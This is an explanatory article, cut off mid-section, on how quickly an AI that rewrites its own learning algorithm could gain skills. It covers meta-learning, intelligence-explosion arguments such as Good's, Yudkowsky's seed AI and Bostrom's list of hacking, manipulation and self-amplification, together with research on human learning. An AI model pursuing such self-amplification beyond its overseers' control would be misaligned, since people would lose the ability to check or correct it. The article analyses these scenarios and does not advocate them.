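# How quickly could an AI system that rewrites its own learning algorithm acquire new skills?

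## What does it mean for an AI system to change how it learns?

A machine-learning system acquires a skill by running a learning algorithm, a procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour. Engineers usually write this procedure in advance, and it stays the same however much the system learns. A self-modifying learner can change the procedure as well as the knowledge it produces. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on this idea. A better procedure would help with every skill the system learned afterwards, so a system that kept improving its procedure might master many specialised abilities in a short time. How short depends on which parts of the learning process the system can change and on which measure of learning speed one uses.

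### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights, and whatever the network has learned sits in those numbers. Take a network that has to name the animal in a photograph. It turns the photograph into a guess, and a formula known as the loss function scores how wrong the guess is. Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

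new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The procedure then repeats with fresh examples, for thousands or millions of steps. As McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explain in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be wasteful, so training uses an estimate from a random batch of examples. Larger batches give less noisy estimates, and extra processors can handle larger batches. But once the estimate is good, enlarging the batch further does little to speed up learning.

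Reinforcement learning can be used when nobody can supply the right answer. The system acts, for instance in a game, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

Either way, the weights change but the learning procedure stays the same. The step size, the loss function, the layout of the network, its starting weights and the order of the examples all affect what the network learns and how fast, and someone has to choose them beforehand. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) uses θ for the weights and ω for these choices about how to learn. Learning a task means finding the θ with the lowest loss on that task's data while ω stays fixed, and changing how the system learns means finding a better ω.

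That second search needs its own loop. The inner loop learns a task, and the outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, checks how well each trained network does on examples it has not seen, and adjusts ω to reduce the total error. The inner loop depends on ω but cannot change it. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) quotes Schaul and Schmidhuber's 2010 definition, which requires the modified learner to be "better than the original learner at learning from additional experience". A chess program that has studied more games plays better chess, but it meets this definition only if it would also learn more from the next thousand games than it would have before.

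Learning a new task faster does not necessarily mean that a system has changed how it learns. A person who speaks Spanish picks up Italian quickly without having found a new way to learn languages, and a network that has trained on one task often learns a related one faster. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish this effect, called transfer, from meta-learning because nothing in the first round of training measured how much it would help the second. The boundary is not sharp, though. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) notes that definitions of self-improving AI typically exclude learning, but that for a neural network, learning and changing the program are similar.

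In some networks, changing the weights also changes the learning algorithm. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method in which the outer loop uses reward to train a network with an internal memory until its weights implement a learning algorithm. That algorithm runs in the network's moment-to-moment activity, so the network keeps learning after the weights stop changing. One therefore has to ask whether later learning runs differently as a result of a change, and who decided what counted as better, not just which part of the system changed.

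### What a system can change

Training changes a network's weights but usually not its learning algorithm. In a conventional network, a fixed algorithm makes the changes, so researchers have to define part of the learning behaviour themselves, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. The algorithm often stays fixed even when a language model produces its own practice material. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement in which an outside optimisation procedure uses experience from the agent's behaviour to update its weights. The learning algorithm does change when an outer loop picks weights for their effect on later learning. The best-known such method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps will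 solve any task in a family. People still choose the family of tasks, the loss function and the gradient-descent rule that both loops use.

A system can also choose which examples to train on, their order, how much weight each gets, and the step size. Hospedales and colleagues count all of these as part of how to learn, so changing them changes the learning algorithm, though sometimes by only one number. It matters more whether the rule for making these choices is fixed or learned, a distinction drawn in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview. A fixed rule might keep the answers that the model rates as most reliable. The selected data then shift as the model changes, but the rule stays the same even if it starts to select badly. Training can correct a learned selector, because it updates the selector along with the model. People still decide how to score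 the selector, usually by performance on test examples that they picked.

The update rule is the clearest example of a part of the learning algorithm that can change. Instead of using "step size × gradient", a small second network can take the gradient as input and output the step, and an outer loop can train this network over many training runs. Outer loops can also learn the loss function in the same way, or search over architectures for the main network. These methods change the learning algorithm, but people still write the outer loop's objective, tasks and optimiser. Kirsch and Schmidhuber object that this merely moves the human engineering up a level.

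Kirsch and Schmidhuber's remedy builds on an idea that Schmidhuber had worked on since the 1980s, a network that can rewrite all of its own variables. The network starts from random values and changes itself, and the only outside influence is a selection rule that runs versions more often if they earn more reward. They tested the method on two tiny tasks. On a gambling task with one winning and one losing option, it found the winner after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, no better than a baseline that made random changes to the weights. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, it improved faster than the baseline, which suggests that selection had favoured useful ways of self-modifying as well as useful behaviour. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the selection rule is itself a minimal outer optimiser. When asking what people still fix, it counts as one,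 because they wrote it and the network cannot alter it.

Ren and colleagues describe a language-model agent as the model's weights plus a scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The scaffold can change too, and edits to it are typically faster than weight updates and easier to undo. Many of these edits are ordinary learning, such as saving a note in memory that a certain website needs a login. Others change how the agent learns, such as adding an instruction to record the cause of each failure before trying again.

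*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that illustrates how much stays fixed even in an ambitious design. A language model proposes edits to the agent's files, including those that hold the model's own prompt and procedure, so the way it makes improvements can also improve. A protected core limits each edit to 12 files and grades the result on familiar tasks and on held-out tasks, which are used only to test whether a gain generalises. Edits cannot change these tests. The core rejects an edit if either score drops by more than 0.03, or if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much as the old one. Any edit with a gain above 0.3 is held until a person reviews it.

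Liu and colleagues argue that current systems hard-code the improvement procedure and vary only what it works on, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The survey also describes exceptions, including a system that evolves its evaluation criteria together with its agents. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) uses a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the first level, a program changes its code without necessarily getting better. At the second, it gets better within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. At the third, it gets better at improving itself, which is what the stronger forecasts mean by recursive self-improvement. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level.

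### What counts as fast

If one AI system learns to translate Finnish in a day and another takes a week, the faster one may have needed fewer examples. It may also have used the same number of examples but run on faster chips, or on a hundred times as many chips, which would have cost far more. Only needing fewer examples counts as better learning in the sense that matters for a system that rewrites its own learning algorithm, and even that measure can be misleading.

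| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve with no better way of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trials (sample efficiency) | Examples or attempts needed to reach a set level of skill | The system starts with more knowledge of the task |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations spent on learning | Engineers write tighter code |
| Wall-clock time | Hours that pass in the world | Faster chips, or more of them at once |
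| Cost | Money spent per skill | Cheaper chips or electricity |
| Number of skills | Skills the system can perform at the set level | More copies, each of which learns a different skill |

The problem in the table's first row, prior knowledge, is central to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In outline, each task contributes

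skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over the tasks, with more weight on the ones that people value. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already holds when training starts. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives along the way. Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that succeeds in training falls well short of what the test demands. A system with the answer built in therefore scores poorly however skilled it is, and so does one that needed vast amounts of practice. Chollet's complaint about measuring skill alone is that developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited data.

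The definition is hard to apply when an outer loop gives a system starting weights that suit a family of tasks, because the system may have become better at learning or may just know more about those tasks beforehand. Chollet distinguishes knowledge priors, which a fair comparison has to control for, from meta-learning priors, which count as part of intelligence, and concedes that the line between them is subjective. Testing on held-out tasks helps distinguish better learning from prior knowledge, especially when those tasks are very different from the training tasks. Hospedales and colleagues warn that an outer loop with few training tasks often produces a learner that overfits those tasks and gains little on new ones.

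*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This dispute is mostly about how to define the word, and Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. For a question about speed, the more serious limitation is that his formula measures information rather than time. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that the formula leaves out. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ a thousandfold in how long they take to learn.

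Hours need their own account. If a system first spends time improving its way of learning and then learns a series of skills, the total wall-clock time is

T = C + the sum over skills of (n × t / p)

where C is the time spent improving the learner, n is the number of trials a skill needs, t is the time per trial, and p is the number of trials that run in parallel. The formula keeps three claims apart that often run together in talk of fast learners. Needing fewer examples lowers n. Running faster lowers t. Running many copies raises p. A better learning algorithm acts mainly on n, whereas t may depend on things that no algorithm can hurry. Turchin makes this point about experiments in nature, which are slow because some physical processes have fixed speeds.

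Dividing by p is valid only if the trials can run in parallel. If each trial depends on the result of the last, a thousand trials take a thousand times t, however many copies are available. Most learning falls somewhere in between, and McCandlish and colleagues estimated where for gradient descent. Its steps must run one after another, so the number of steps sets the minimum training time. Larger batches reduce that number almost in proportion up to a critical batch size, beyond which they help little.

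An invented example shows how quickly the benefit of larger batches shrinks. Suppose a task needs at least 1,000 training steps, however large the batch, and at least 1 million examples, however small the batch. The critical batch size is the ratio of the two, 1,000 examples. By the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, batches of 100 would need 11,000 steps, batches of 1,000 would need 2,000, and batches of 10,000 would need 1,100. The first tenfold increase in parallel work makes training 5.5 times as fast. The second less than doubles the speed and raises the number of examples processed from 2 million to 11 million. The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that batches of tens of thousands were useful for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and batches of millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. Running many copies in parallel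 can therefore help a great deal in one domain and hardly at all in another.

The other term, C, determines whether improving the learner is worthwhile. Suppose, again for illustration, that the improvement takes 1,000 hours and cuts the time per skill from 100 hours to 20. Each skill then takes 80 fewer hours, so the improvement saves time overall from the 13th skill on. After 12 skills, the improved learner has used 1,240 hours, compared with 1,200 for the original. After 13, the totals are 1,260 and 1,300. After 100, they are 3,000 and 10,000. As the number of skills grows, the improved learner's advantage approaches a factor of five but never reaches it.

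The result depends on how widely the improvement applies. If it helped with only every second skill, the average saving would fall to 40 hours, and the system would need to learn 25 skills to recover the time spent on the improvement. The delay also matters, because a rival that skipped the improvement and started learning at once would have ten skills before the self-improver began on its first. Turchin argues that a system racing against such a rival may prefer only a little self-optimisation. He also describes an "optimization trap", in which the promised gains always look so large that the system never returns to its original problem.

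## Why might such a system acquire many skills quickly?

People who expect rapid skill acquisition think that an AI system could improve its own learning algorithm cheaply, and that the improvement would help with many skills. They put the argument in different ways, but most versions rest on the same claims:

1. Learning is itself a skill, so a system can get better at it.
2. An AI system can inspect and edit the code and weights that carry out its learning, which a person cannot do with a brain.
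3. A better way of learning helps in many domains, and not only in the one where the system found it.
4. A digital learner can run faster than a brain, work on many tasks in parallel, and pass on what it has learned by copying.
5. A system that works on its learning ability first will therefore have many other skills soon afterwards.

The claim about speed and copying holds even for a system that never changes its learning algorithm. How much self-modification speeds up learning depends mostly on whether improvements in one domain carry over to others. The claim about editing is weaker than it looks, because a program can read all its weights without knowing which ones to change.

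Nothing in the list requires recursive self-improvement, which the most dramatic forecasts add. One large and general gain would be enough.

### From child machines to seed AI

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, credits Alan Turing with the idea of building the learner first. In 1950 Turing estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. He proposed instead to imitate a child's mind and then educate it, which Hall estimates would take less than 1% of the effort. Hall argues that programmers have to build the abilities to learn and form concepts in any case, because adult minds still have them. They might as well build those first and let the machine learn the rest.

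In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". His argument is about design in general, so it applies to learning only if the better-designed machines also learn better.

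Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later used the term "seed AI" for a system designed to improve itself. He defended the idea in a late-2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Yudkowsky's account, a new AI is too weak to get far alone, so its programmers make most of the improvements at first. At some point its own improvements become large enough to lead to further ones. He compares the change to reinvesting the interest from a bond instead of spending it.

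Yudkowsky thinks that such a process can stall, and he gives examples. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer, can optimise itself, but this speeds it up only once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky expects self-improving systems either to stall in this way or to improve very quickly, because progress at a human pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

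He uses evolution as evidence that a modest change in design can produce broad ability. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees can. He infers that natural selection did not meet diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level. He considers the evolutionary record only weak evidence on whether general intelligence has a sharp threshold, and he allows that it may not apply to AI systems that people program. The comparison also mixes brain design with accumulated knowledge, since much of what separates an engineer from a chimpanzee is knowledge that earlier generations collected.

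The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists several abilities that would make an AI system powerful, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Intelligence amplification, the ability to make itself more intelligent, has a special place on the list because a system could use it to acquire the others. Bostrom also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and they correspond fairly well to the three ways of learning faster:

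| Bostrom's term | What it means | What it changes for a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | A mind that thinks faster than people | Less time per trial |
| Collective superintelligence | Many smaller minds that together outperform existing ones | More trials at once |
| Quality superintelligence | A mind at least as fast as a person's and much smarter | Fewer trials per skill |

Hall also separates speed from learning ability. He predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run the same software 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. He estimated that the AI could then take a college course in 10 minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. His estimate of one second to read an average book is too low, since a book that takes a person five hours would take 18 seconds at that speed. Such a system would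 learn no more from each book than a person does, and the figures hold only if it never has to wait for anything outside the computer.

Hall cares more about whether any learner could improve without limit. He thinks the scientific community already does. Individual scientists get stuck, grow old and become set in their ways, but he sees no limit to what science as a whole can learn. He reasons that if engineers can build one human-level machine, they can build a community of them.

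This leads him to forecast slower progress than Yudkowsky does. He thinks self-improvement could run without limit only once there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. Some of his other reasons for calm are now out of date. In 2007 he thought that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and he described automatic programming as one of AI's least developed subfields, which is no longer true.

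### Sotala on the speed of capability growth

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala asks how much more capable than people AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn from small amounts of data which actions will best serve one's goals, which makes sample efficiency central.

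Drawing on research into human experts, Sotala divides expertise into pattern recognition and simulation. Pattern recognition lets a firefighter identify a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. Simulation is working out in one's head what is happening in an unfamiliar situation and what each action would cause. An AI system would need both, and Sotala considers separately how fast each could grow.

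Larger simulations need more computing power or better software. Adding RAM would not be enough, since even a simulated human brain would not gain working memory from it. Sotala finds hardware progress hard to predict, but he thinks better algorithms could come mostly from theoretical and mathematical research. This suggests that an AI system could first become expert in mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, and then use those skills to make better use of its hardware. He considers mathematics a plausible early target because much of it consists of recognising which known method or result fits a problem.

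Sotala also argues that small increases in simulation size might bring large gains. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than others predicted events 100 days ahead. They had only a few hours a day for many questions, so he infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than the others. But they may equally have judged the same factors better, in which case their success is weak evidence of what a larger simulation would achieve.

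Sotala's argument about pattern recognition starts from the fact that some people learn faster than others from the same experience. Researchers have linked this difference to working memory, control of attention and long-term memory. Sotala finds it at least plausible that an AI system could improve its own counterparts of these through theory and in-house experiments. It might then absorb huge datasets, as neural networks already do, and also learn from less data than a person needs. He distinguishes these two gains, the first in time and the second in training data.

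He expects sharply diminishing returns to intelligence at some point but sees no reason for them to begin at the human level. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and none of them is related to how useful more intelligence would be. He adds that more ability still helps at the top of the human range. Among people who scored in the top 1% on tests taken when they were young, 32% of the highest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter. These figures describe careers, though, and are only indirect evidence of how fast people learn.

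The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge requires interaction with the world, and interaction takes time. Sotala answers that a learner can also get feedback from records. Chess players, for example, study published games by guessing the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from records of human games and from games against itself. Sotala concedes that a computer cannot simulate people, though it can simulate chess and Go perfectly. He suggests that an AI system could learn social skills by testing its predictions against the vast amount of human interaction already online. Learning mathematics or software security would require little contact with the outside world, while learning physics would probably require new experiments.

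His answer works better for prediction than for action. An archive of negotiations shows how people responded to past offers, but a learner with a new strategy needs to know how they would have responded to an offer that nobody thought of.

Sotala concludes that one cannot rule out AI systems acquiring significant real-world capabilities "in a relatively brief time". Roughly human-level systems could advance very fast if they only needed larger simulations and more parallel streams of attention, but they might not if they needed new ideas.

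The abstract of an early 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* left open the possibility that AI systems could become dominant actors within days or weeks, and stated that there was no nontrivial lower bound on the time required. The revised abstract drops both statements. The change is sensible, because the fact that researchers haven't proven a minimum time is no reason to expect a short one.

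### Would one improvement help with everything?

In the debate, Hanson objects to the step from one improvement to many skills. He asks readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help its staff build better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson then asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

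The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better and better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He writes that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

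Hanson similarly holds that a mind's ability comes mostly from accumulated content and much less from any one architecture. A chemist knows thousands of reactions and a lawyer knows thousands of cases, and neither's knowledge helps much with the other's work. If most skills are like this, a system with a better learning algorithm would still have a lot to learn for each one.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools helped the team without changing their brains, whereas an AI system that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that does the inventing. Hanson answers that one kind of growth has made further kinds possible before, and that the dispute is about how closely those cases resemble this one.

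This exchange does not settle how much content matters for speed. A better learner might need fewer examples to learn the same content, and copies of it could gather content in parallel and share it. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest where nobody has written the content down and each piece takes time to discover. Language models, which came after the debate, partly support both sides, because a single training procedure gives them many skills, but only after they have processed an enormous amount of human writing.

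Hall discusses a more technical reason to doubt that one improvement could help everywhere. Every learner has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data over others. Stronger assumptions speed up learning on the problems they fit, but they fit fewer problems. A system that changed its learning algorithm to master chess sooner might therefore become slower at learning languages. Hall replies that people also build up a more general bias through experience, and that a community can search through many biases until it finds one that suits the problem. However, this search adds to the time needed to improve the learner. It also requires learners with different biases, since a thousand copies of one system would begin with the same assumptions and could all get stuck at the same point.

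François Chollet made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence is situational. A mind works as part of a larger system that includes its body, surroundings and culture, and much of what people call human intelligence sits outside the brain in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted child who grew up without any of these would not work out modern physics. On this view, a better brain would soon gain little by itself, because its environment would limit it.

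Hall's paper contains a partial answer. Human brains evolved before anyone studied physics or built computers, yet people have learned the mathematics of computation and Newtonian mechanics, which conflicts with their native intuitions about motion. A learner can therefore go far beyond the surroundings that shaped it. But people needed many generations to get there, as Chollet's objection would predict. An AI system that trains on human writing can learn these results without repeating that process. To go beyond what humans have recorded, it has to run its own experiments.

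### The limits of prediction

Other critics point to limits in the world that a system has to learn about. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom the 2016 draft quotes at length, points out that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, so beyond some horizon extra computing power does not help. Weather forecasters, for example, can measure the atmosphere only roughly, and small measurement errors grow as the forecast runs forward. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Lawrence concludes that limits on prediction also limit intelligent decisions.

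Sotala accepts that the limits exist but denies that people are necessarily close to them. How predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until forecasters learned from modern meteorology what to look for. Skill also does not require certainty. Nobody can predict the cards in poker, but better players still win more over time. Experts at most games cannot work out a winning plan from the first move. They respond well as the game develops, and Sotala expects a capable AI system to do the same.

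Lawrence's argument is about a limit on how good a learner can become, not on how fast it improves. Where that limit is low, a fast learner might reach it quickly and gain little. Unpredictability does slow learning when it hides feedback, which a better learning algorithm would not supply. Sotala notes that intelligence analysts may never find out whether a judgement was right, and that expertise cannot develop without such feedback.

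### What the argument depends on

Whether a self-modifying learner would acquire many skills quickly depends on several matters of fact:

- how far a better learning algorithm can cut the number of examples that a skill requires, and whether people are already near the limit;
- whether an improvement that a system finds on one set of tasks also helps on very different tasks;
- whether a system can keep its old skills while it adds new ones;
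- how much of the time needed to learn a skill goes into experiments, human responses and other things that faster computers cannot hurry;
- how much each improvement costs to find, and whether the next one costs more or less.

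## How quickly do people acquire skills?

People can pick up a narrow skill within minutes. But Anderson (1982) estimated that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours to learn to a reasonable standard, and chess masters have usually practised for thousands of hours. The time depends on how much there is to learn, the standard required, what the learner already knows and how soon they discover their mistakes.

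### The learning curve

Practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one equation describes this pattern in tasks as different as making cigars and reading upside-down text. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives their power law of practice as

Y = aX⁻ᵇ

where Y is the error rate or the time a task takes, X is the number of practice trials, a reflects the difficulty of the skill, and b is the rate of learning.

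Suppose that a person's nth attempt at a task takes a × n^(−b) seconds, where a is 60 and b is 0.3. The first attempt takes 60 seconds, the tenth about 30, the hundredth about 15 and the thousandth about 7.5. Halving the time requires ten times as many total attempts. The same person would therefore seem to learn much faster if the target were 30 seconds than if it were 7.5.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the power law of practice in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). Most of the evidence for the law came from averages over many people. When they fitted curves to individual learners, an exponential curve fit better than a power curve. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save.

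Averaging can make exponential curves look like a power curve. Suppose two people each start 60 seconds above their best possible time, and one halves this excess every 10 trials and the other every 100. Their average excess falls by 28% over the first 10 trials but by only 7% between trials 100 and 110, because the faster learner has almost reached their best time. The group's learning rate appears to fall, although each person's excess shrinks by a constant percentage per trial.

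Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept that averaging misled the early researchers, but say that both curves assume improvement slows steadily from the first trial, which is sometimes clearly wrong. In most of the experimental tasks they analysed, they found support for a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and the usual exponential curve starts later.

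One explanation for the speed-up is a process Anderson calls knowledge compilation. In his theory, beginners have to recall facts and apply them one at a time. For example, a new driver remembers being told to press the clutch before moving the gear lever. Practice turns such facts into rules that link a situation directly to an action, and then merges sequences of rules into single steps.

Compilation makes a method faster without replacing it. Someone who types with two fingers speeds up for a while and then levels off. Switching to touch typing slows them down for some weeks but eventually lets them type faster than before. The learning curve for one method is therefore little guide to what someone could achieve with a better one.

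### How much do learning rates differ?

If some people learned ten times as fast as others from the same practice, the average brain would be far from the best possible learner. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, looked for such differences in 27 datasets from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The data covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computer science.

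They divided each subject into small skills and fitted a model to the students' answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

Both the starting level and the learning rate can differ between students and between skills. According to *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), the typical student began at about 65% accuracy and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%, the standard for mastery. Each attempt raised the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 9%.

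Students differed greatly in where they started and very little in how fast they improved:

| What differs between students | Attempts to mastery at the 25th percentile | Attempts to mastery at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | about 13 | about 4 |
| Learning rate | about 8 | about 7 |

Later studies found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, confirmed it for more than 15,000 students on a mathematics tutoring system. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, confirmed it for 7,161 students, who needed a median of 7.22 attempts on exercises that came from a language model. Both groups worked for the companies whose products they studied. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, an analysis of more than 612,000 interactions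 in online chemistry courses, found that students with weak mathematics skills started lower on mathematical topics but learned them at nearly the same rate.

Part of this regularity comes from how learning rate is defined. *Critique of Paper*, a blog post, points out that the study measures improvement during practice, after students have read a text or heard a lecture. A student who understands the lecture might start at 75% and need three or four practice questions, while one who half follows it might start at 55% and need 13. Most people would call the first student a faster learner, but the model treats the difference as initial knowledge.

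The estimate also depends on which attempts go into the model. Lee and colleagues obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and were able to refit the model to 20 of them using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge hardly changed. One possible reason they suggest is that the model fits a straight line to a curve that flattens, so its slope depends on how far along the curve a student went. Another is that many tutoring programs stop setting questions once a student has mastered a skill, so more of the long records come from struggling students.

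Even after the correction, typical students learn at fairly similar rates. A student at the 75th percentile learns nearly twice as fast as one at the 25th, according to a rough calculation from the medians that Lee and colleagues report, assuming a bell-shaped spread. That difference is much larger than the original gap of one attempt, but far smaller than a factor of ten. However, all these students had immediate feedback and hints, and each skill was small.

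### Practice and expertise

Expertise in a field such as chess or music takes much longer to acquire than a single small skill. *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) gives the best-known account of how people acquire it. The paper defines deliberate practice as structured activity with the explicit goal of improving performance, as opposed to work or play. The best violinists in the study estimated that they had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours by age 20, compared with about 7,800 hours for good violinists and about 4,600 for the least accomplished group. Popular books turned the first figure into a "10,000-hour rule", but it is an average for one group of violinists and doesn't show that expertise requires that many hours.

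Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in final performance. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this claim by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They calculated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, goes along with differences in accumulated practice. They revised their figures slightly in a 2018 *Corrigendum*, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected values:

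| Domain | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | less than 1% | 1% |
| All domains | 12% | 14% |

These percentages don't measure how much practice helps. Hambrick and colleagues describe a college student who could repeat about 7 random digits when he began training and 79 after more than 200 hours. If everyone trained for 200 hours and improved by different amounts, practice would explain none of the variance between them, even though nobody could have improved without it.

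Hours of practice are a poor guide to how quickly someone will become an expert. In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, the reported practice needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. That is nearly a factor of eight, a much larger spread than among students learning small skills. Differences in talent may explain some of it, but so may starting age, the quality of coaching and errors of memory, since players estimated their own hours. Memory errors are a concern in this research generally, because practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past but only 5% in studies that used running logs.

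Ericsson rejected the meta-analysis because, in his view, 87 of its 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had cited some of the same studies as evidence for his theory, and that he has been inconsistent about whether a teacher must design the practice. A reanalysis with stricter criteria estimated that deliberate practice explained at least 29% of the variance in performance. That leaves much unexplained, but it supports the view that an hour of well-designed practice improves performance more than an hour of other activity in the field. The meta-analysis's result for professions is the least secure because it rests on seven estimates from only 321 people.

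### Why experience does not always produce expertise

In some occupations, people with long experience perform little better than novices. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau compared such occupations with ones where experts do well. In his lists, which Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters perform well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors and stock brokers perform badly.

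Shanteau traced much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters repeat the same task using the same criteria, and they soon find out whether they were right. They can also use formal tools to work out why a forecast failed. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner commits another crime, and never learns what the prisoners who stayed in prison would have done. After ten years, a forecaster can therefore have thousands of scored predictions to learn from, while a parole officer can have only a small, biased sample.

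Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein similarly concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable connection to what happens next, and people must have enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and nurses.

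A learner can have plenty of feedback and still learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Consistent with this account, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. These figures predate the correction. The comparison also mixes very different activities, so predictability may not be the only cause of the differences.

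A lack of valid cues hurts learning speed more than slow feedback does. Slow feedback lengthens each trial, but patient learners can still improve. Without valid cues, a learner gains nothing from further trials, however good its learning algorithm.

### Can people improve their own learning?

The clearest early demonstration of learning to learn comes from *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949). The psychologist Harry Harlow showed rhesus monkeys two objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The same object covered the food on every trial, whether it was on the left or the right. After several trials Harlow switched to a new pair, and he repeated this with hundreds of pairs.

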